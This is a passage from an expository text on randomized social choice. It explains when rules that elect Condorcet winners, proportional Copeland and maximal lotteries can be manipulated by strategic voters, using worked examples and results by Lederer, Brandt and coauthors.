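| 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Report acb in the second profile |

So an abc voter would gain by lying in one of the two profiles unless they value the middle alternative exactly halfway between the best and the worst.

Lederer proves that voters with equally spaced utilities can never manipulate this rule when there are three alternatives. For such a voter, the draw has the same expected utility as their second choice. Creating a Condorcet winner therefore benefits the voter only if the new winner is their favourite, but they already support their favourite in every comparison, so lying cannot help it. Removing a Condorcet winner benefits them only if it is their last choice, which they already oppose in every comparison. Replacing one Condorcet winner with another doesn't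 benefit them either, because the Condorcet rule is strategyproof on its domain.

Lederer also shows that, for three alternatives and odd n, no other rule that always elects Condorcet winners has this property. Let p be the lottery that some other rule assigns to the three-voter cycle.

- Voter 1 can get b for certain by reporting bac. With equally spaced utilities, honesty is at least as good only if p(a) ≥ p(c).
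- Voter 2 can get c by reporting cba, so we need p(b) ≥ p(a).
- Voter 3 can get a by reporting acb, so we need p(c) ≥ p(b).

All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal. In larger electorates, these changes may require several voters with the same ranking, but the argument still works because if such a group could gain by switching together, then as they switched one at a time, at least one of them would gain by switching.

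For even n, other rules qualify because they can treat ties differently. One of Lederer's examples assigns probability 1/2 to each of two alternatives when each is ranked first by exactly half of the voters.

### Four or more alternatives

Equally spaced utilities no longer make it possible to avoid manipulation once there is a fourth alternative. Lederer proves that, with at least four alternatives and five, seven, or at least nine voters, every rule that always elects Condorcet winners is manipulable. This holds for any pattern of utilities, such as 3, 2, 1, 0 from first choice to last, even if every voter has that same pattern.

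The proof uses both kinds of lie. Each voter has utility 1 for their first choice, s for their second, t for their third and 0 for their last, where s is greater than t. Therefore, either s is above 1/2 or t is below it.

Suppose s is above 1/2 and three voters have the rankings abdc, bcda and cadb. There is no Condorcet winner, because a, b and c form a cycle. Each voter can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top. If everyone is honest, some lottery picks the winner. If it picks a, b or c, one voter gets utility 1, another gets s and the third gets 0, an average of (1 + s)/3. If it picks d, each voter gets t. Both averages are less than s, so at least one voter expects less than s from honesty and gains by lying.

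Now suppose t is below 1/2. Here the proof needs five voters, and the cycle is the result of a lie:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | adbc | cdab | bdca | abcd | cbad |

If voter 1's true ranking is adcb, reporting it makes c the Condorcet winner, which is worth only t to voter 1. Reporting adbc instead creates the cycle. Similarly, voter 2's true ranking could be cdba, or voter 3's could be bdac. In each case, the other four voters report the ballots in the table, and a voter who reports honestly gets their third choice. Under these true rankings, the three voters get an average of (1 + t)/3 if the lottery at the cycle selects a, b or c, and s each if it selects d. Both are more than t, so at least one of the three gains by lying.

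With three alternatives, a voter's second choice is also their next-to-last, so giving it a utility of exactly 1/2 blocks both arguments. No utility function can block both when there are four or more alternatives.

Strategyproofness is easier to achieve if a rule only has to elect alternatives that a majority ranks first. One of Lederer's rules elects such an alternative if there is one and otherwise draws at random from the alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. With four alternatives, it is strategyproof for voters with utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0, because the drop from first choice to second is as large as the drops from second to third and from second to fourth combined. Another rule elects an alternative that all but k voters rank first, if there is one, and otherwise uses the uniform random dictatorship. It is strategyproof for voters whose drop from first choice to second is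 at least k times their drop from second choice to last.

Such rules work because the voters they protect strongly prefer their favourites. Lederer shows that if voters can be nearly indifferent between their two best alternatives, an ex post efficient rule can do little better than the uniform random dictatorship at giving a widely supported favourite a high probability.

### How much probability a Condorcet winner can keep

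A rule that is strategyproof on all profiles can still favor Condorcet winners. Brandt, Lederer and Romen prove that, with at least three voters, no strategyproof SDS can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. Proportional Copeland reaches this limit, and with three or more alternatives it is the only anonymous, neutral and strategyproof rule that does.

| Alternatives | Uniform draw | Best strategyproof guarantee | Condorcet rule on its own domain |
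|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 100% |

With two voters, the bound doesn't hold, because any random dictatorship then elects a Condorcet winner for certain.

To prove the bound, Brandt, Lederer and Romen first take any strategyproof rule and average it over all ways of renaming the voters and the alternatives. The resulting rule is strategyproof, anonymous and neutral, and it guarantees a Condorcet winner at least as high a probability as the original rule did. By Barberà's 1979 theorem, it is a mixture of a supporting size rule and a point voting rule.

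A supporting size rule draws two of the m alternatives at random and chooses between them, so no alternative can win with probability above 2/m. Under a point voting rule, an alternative's probability of winning depends only on its own positions on the ballots. Suppose three voters report abc, bac and abc, so that a is the Condorcet winner. If voter 1 reports cba instead, b becomes the Condorcet winner, although its position on every ballot is unchanged. In the original profile, a point voting rule must therefore give both a and b at least the probability it guarantees to a Condorcet winner. That guarantee can't be more than 1/2, which is below the supporting size limit of 2/3 for three alternatives. With more alternatives, the same argument can require the rule to give about half of them the guaranteed probability in one profile.

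Without neutrality, other rules also reach 2/m. For example, we can place the alternatives in a circle, draw one of the m neighbouring pairs at random and hold a majority vote between the two. A Condorcet winner belongs to two of the pairs and wins whenever either is drawn. With four or more alternatives, this rule differs from proportional Copeland, which can also draw pairs that aren't neighbours.

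The guarantee reduces efficiency. Brandt, Lederer and Romen show that, with m ≥ 4 alternatives and at least five voters, a strategyproof rule that gives any Condorcet winner probability at least α must, at some profile, give a Pareto-dominated alternative probability at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1). With four alternatives and α = 1/2, an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative wins with probability at least 1/3 at some profile. The anonymous and neutral strategyproof rules that attain this bound are exactly the mixtures of proportional Copeland and the uniform random dictatorship.

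Accepting a little inefficiency doesn't allow many new strategyproof rules either. If a strategyproof rule for ten alternatives never gives a Pareto-dominated alternative a probability above 5 percent, it is a mixture that puts at least half its weight on random dictatorships.

### Maximal lotteries in a cycle

Maximal lotteries elect the Condorcet winner with certainty when one exists, and use the majority margins to choose a lottery when majority preferences form a cycle. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) calls a maximal lottery a randomized analogue of a Condorcet winner because no alternative beats it on average.

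Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The probability of each alternative is then proportional to the margin between the other two:

p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = g(b,c) : g(c,a) : g(a,b).

We can check this by comparing the lottery with a. The lottery gains g(c,a) when it selects c and loses g(a,b) when it selects b. With these probabilities, the expected gain equals the expected loss, and the same is true against b and c. In the three-voter cycle, all the margins are 1, so each alternative gets probability 1/3.

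With unequal margins, voters can gain by lying. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example with five voters, in which one of the two voters whose true ranking is bca gains by reporting cab.

| | Honest ballots | One bca voter reports cab |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |
| g(a,b), g(b,c), g(c,a) | 1, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
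| Probabilities of a, b, c | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 |

The lie moves probability 2/5 from the voter's last choice to their second choice and leaves their favourite's probability unchanged, so the voter gains whatever their utilities are. The uniform draw avoids this manipulation because both profiles have a cycle and so lead to the same lottery.

Maximal lotteries also have the fault that adding an alternative can raise the probability of an existing one, as *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) points out. If three voters rank only a and b and two of them prefer a, then b has probability 0. Adding c can turn the ballots into abc, bca and cab, which raises b's probability to 1/3. The uniform draw has the same fault.

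Maximal lotteries do better in other respects. Brandl and Brandt prove that this is the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, the combined electorate chooses it too. Composition-consistency concerns alternatives that stand next to each other on every ballot, such as several versions of one proposal. It requires that their total probability not depend on how voters rank them among themselves, and that the rule divide this total in the same proportions as if they were the only alternatives.

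Population-consistency is a form of reinforcement. In the nine-voter example that rules out reinforcement for Condorcet extensions without lotteries, the maximal lottery for the original three voters selects a with certainty, and the one for the six newcomers is uniform. Since the two groups have no lottery in common, population-consistency doesn't restrict the result when they vote together, and the rule can elect b, the Condorcet winner of all nine. Reinforcement is the property theorists most associate with Borda's rule, so *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* presents maximal lotteries as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

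### Weaker forms of strategyproofness

Under full strategyproofness, no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever their utilities are. A weaker version assumes that voters compare two lotteries by drawing one alternative independently from each. A voter prefers the first lottery if it is more likely to produce the better of the two alternatives than the worse one.

With three alternatives, a voter who compares lotteries in this way is indifferent between getting their second choice for certain and a uniform draw, because the draw is better with probability 1/3 and worse with probability 1/3. Like a voter with equally spaced utilities, this voter therefore has no reason to manipulate the extended Condorcet rule. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong show that a version of the rule with special provisions for ties is strategyproof in this sense for three alternatives.

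For four or more alternatives and odd n of at least five, they prove that no rule that always elects Condorcet winners is strategyproof even in this weaker sense. Their proof uses two profiles that differ in only one ballot. Such a rule must pick uniformly at random from a, b and c in the first profile, and from a, b and d in the second. The voter whose ballot changes prefers d to c and so gains by lying.

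Maximal lotteries also fail the test, as the five-voter example shows. But they avoid the no-show paradox for voters who compare lotteries by the chance of a better outcome, since these voters never gain by abstaining.

In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) study a still weaker condition. A lie counts as a successful manipulation only if it raises the voter's expected utility under every utility function that fits their ranking.

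The extended Condorcet rule meets this condition for any number of alternatives. A voter prefers a certain winner to a uniform draw under all utilities only if that winner is their favourite, and prefers the draw under all utilities only if that winner is their last choice. As before, no voter can lie to turn a draw into a certain win for their favourite, or a certain win for their last choice into a draw. Maximal lotteries fail the condition because the lie in the five-voter example benefits the voter under all utilities.

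Another fault of the extended Condorcet rule is that it can elect an alternative that every voter ranks last. If three voters report abcd, bcad and cabd, it elects d with probability 1/4. Brandt and Lederer describe a large family of weakly strategyproof rules, some of which are better. One always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it gives each alternative a probability proportional to a high power of its number of pairwise wins, counting a tie as half a win. In the example above, a, b and c have two wins each and d has none, so d gets probability 0.

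A Pareto-dominated alternative can have wins, but at least one fewer than the alternative that dominates it. With five alternatives, its score is at most 3/4 of the dominating alternative's. If we raise the scores to the 20th power, its probability is at most (3/4)^20, or about 0.3 percent. A higher power makes this bound as small as we like, but the probability stays above zero if the dominated alternative has any wins.

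Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule can always elect Condorcet winners and be fully ex post efficient, but this remains open. They have proved the conjecture for rules that always draw uniformly from some set of alternatives, when there are at least five alternatives and n is odd and at least five. They also prove that, with five or more alternatives, no neutral rule that depends only on the majority margins and is defined for electorates of every size can be both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient. Felix Brandt showed in 2015 that if voters may rank alternatives as equal, no weakly strategyproof rule, efficient or not, always elects Condorcet winners.

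Weak strategyproofness does little to deter an individual voter from lying. It permits both lies in the three-voter examples above, since each helps the voter under some utilities but not others. But voters know their own utilities, and one of those lies would help any voter whose middle alternative is not exactly halfway between the other two. The condition is more useful against advice that would benefit everyone with the same ranking. A party could not truthfully tell all its abc supporters that a particular false ballot is sure to improve their expected outcome, because that depends on how much each of them likes b.
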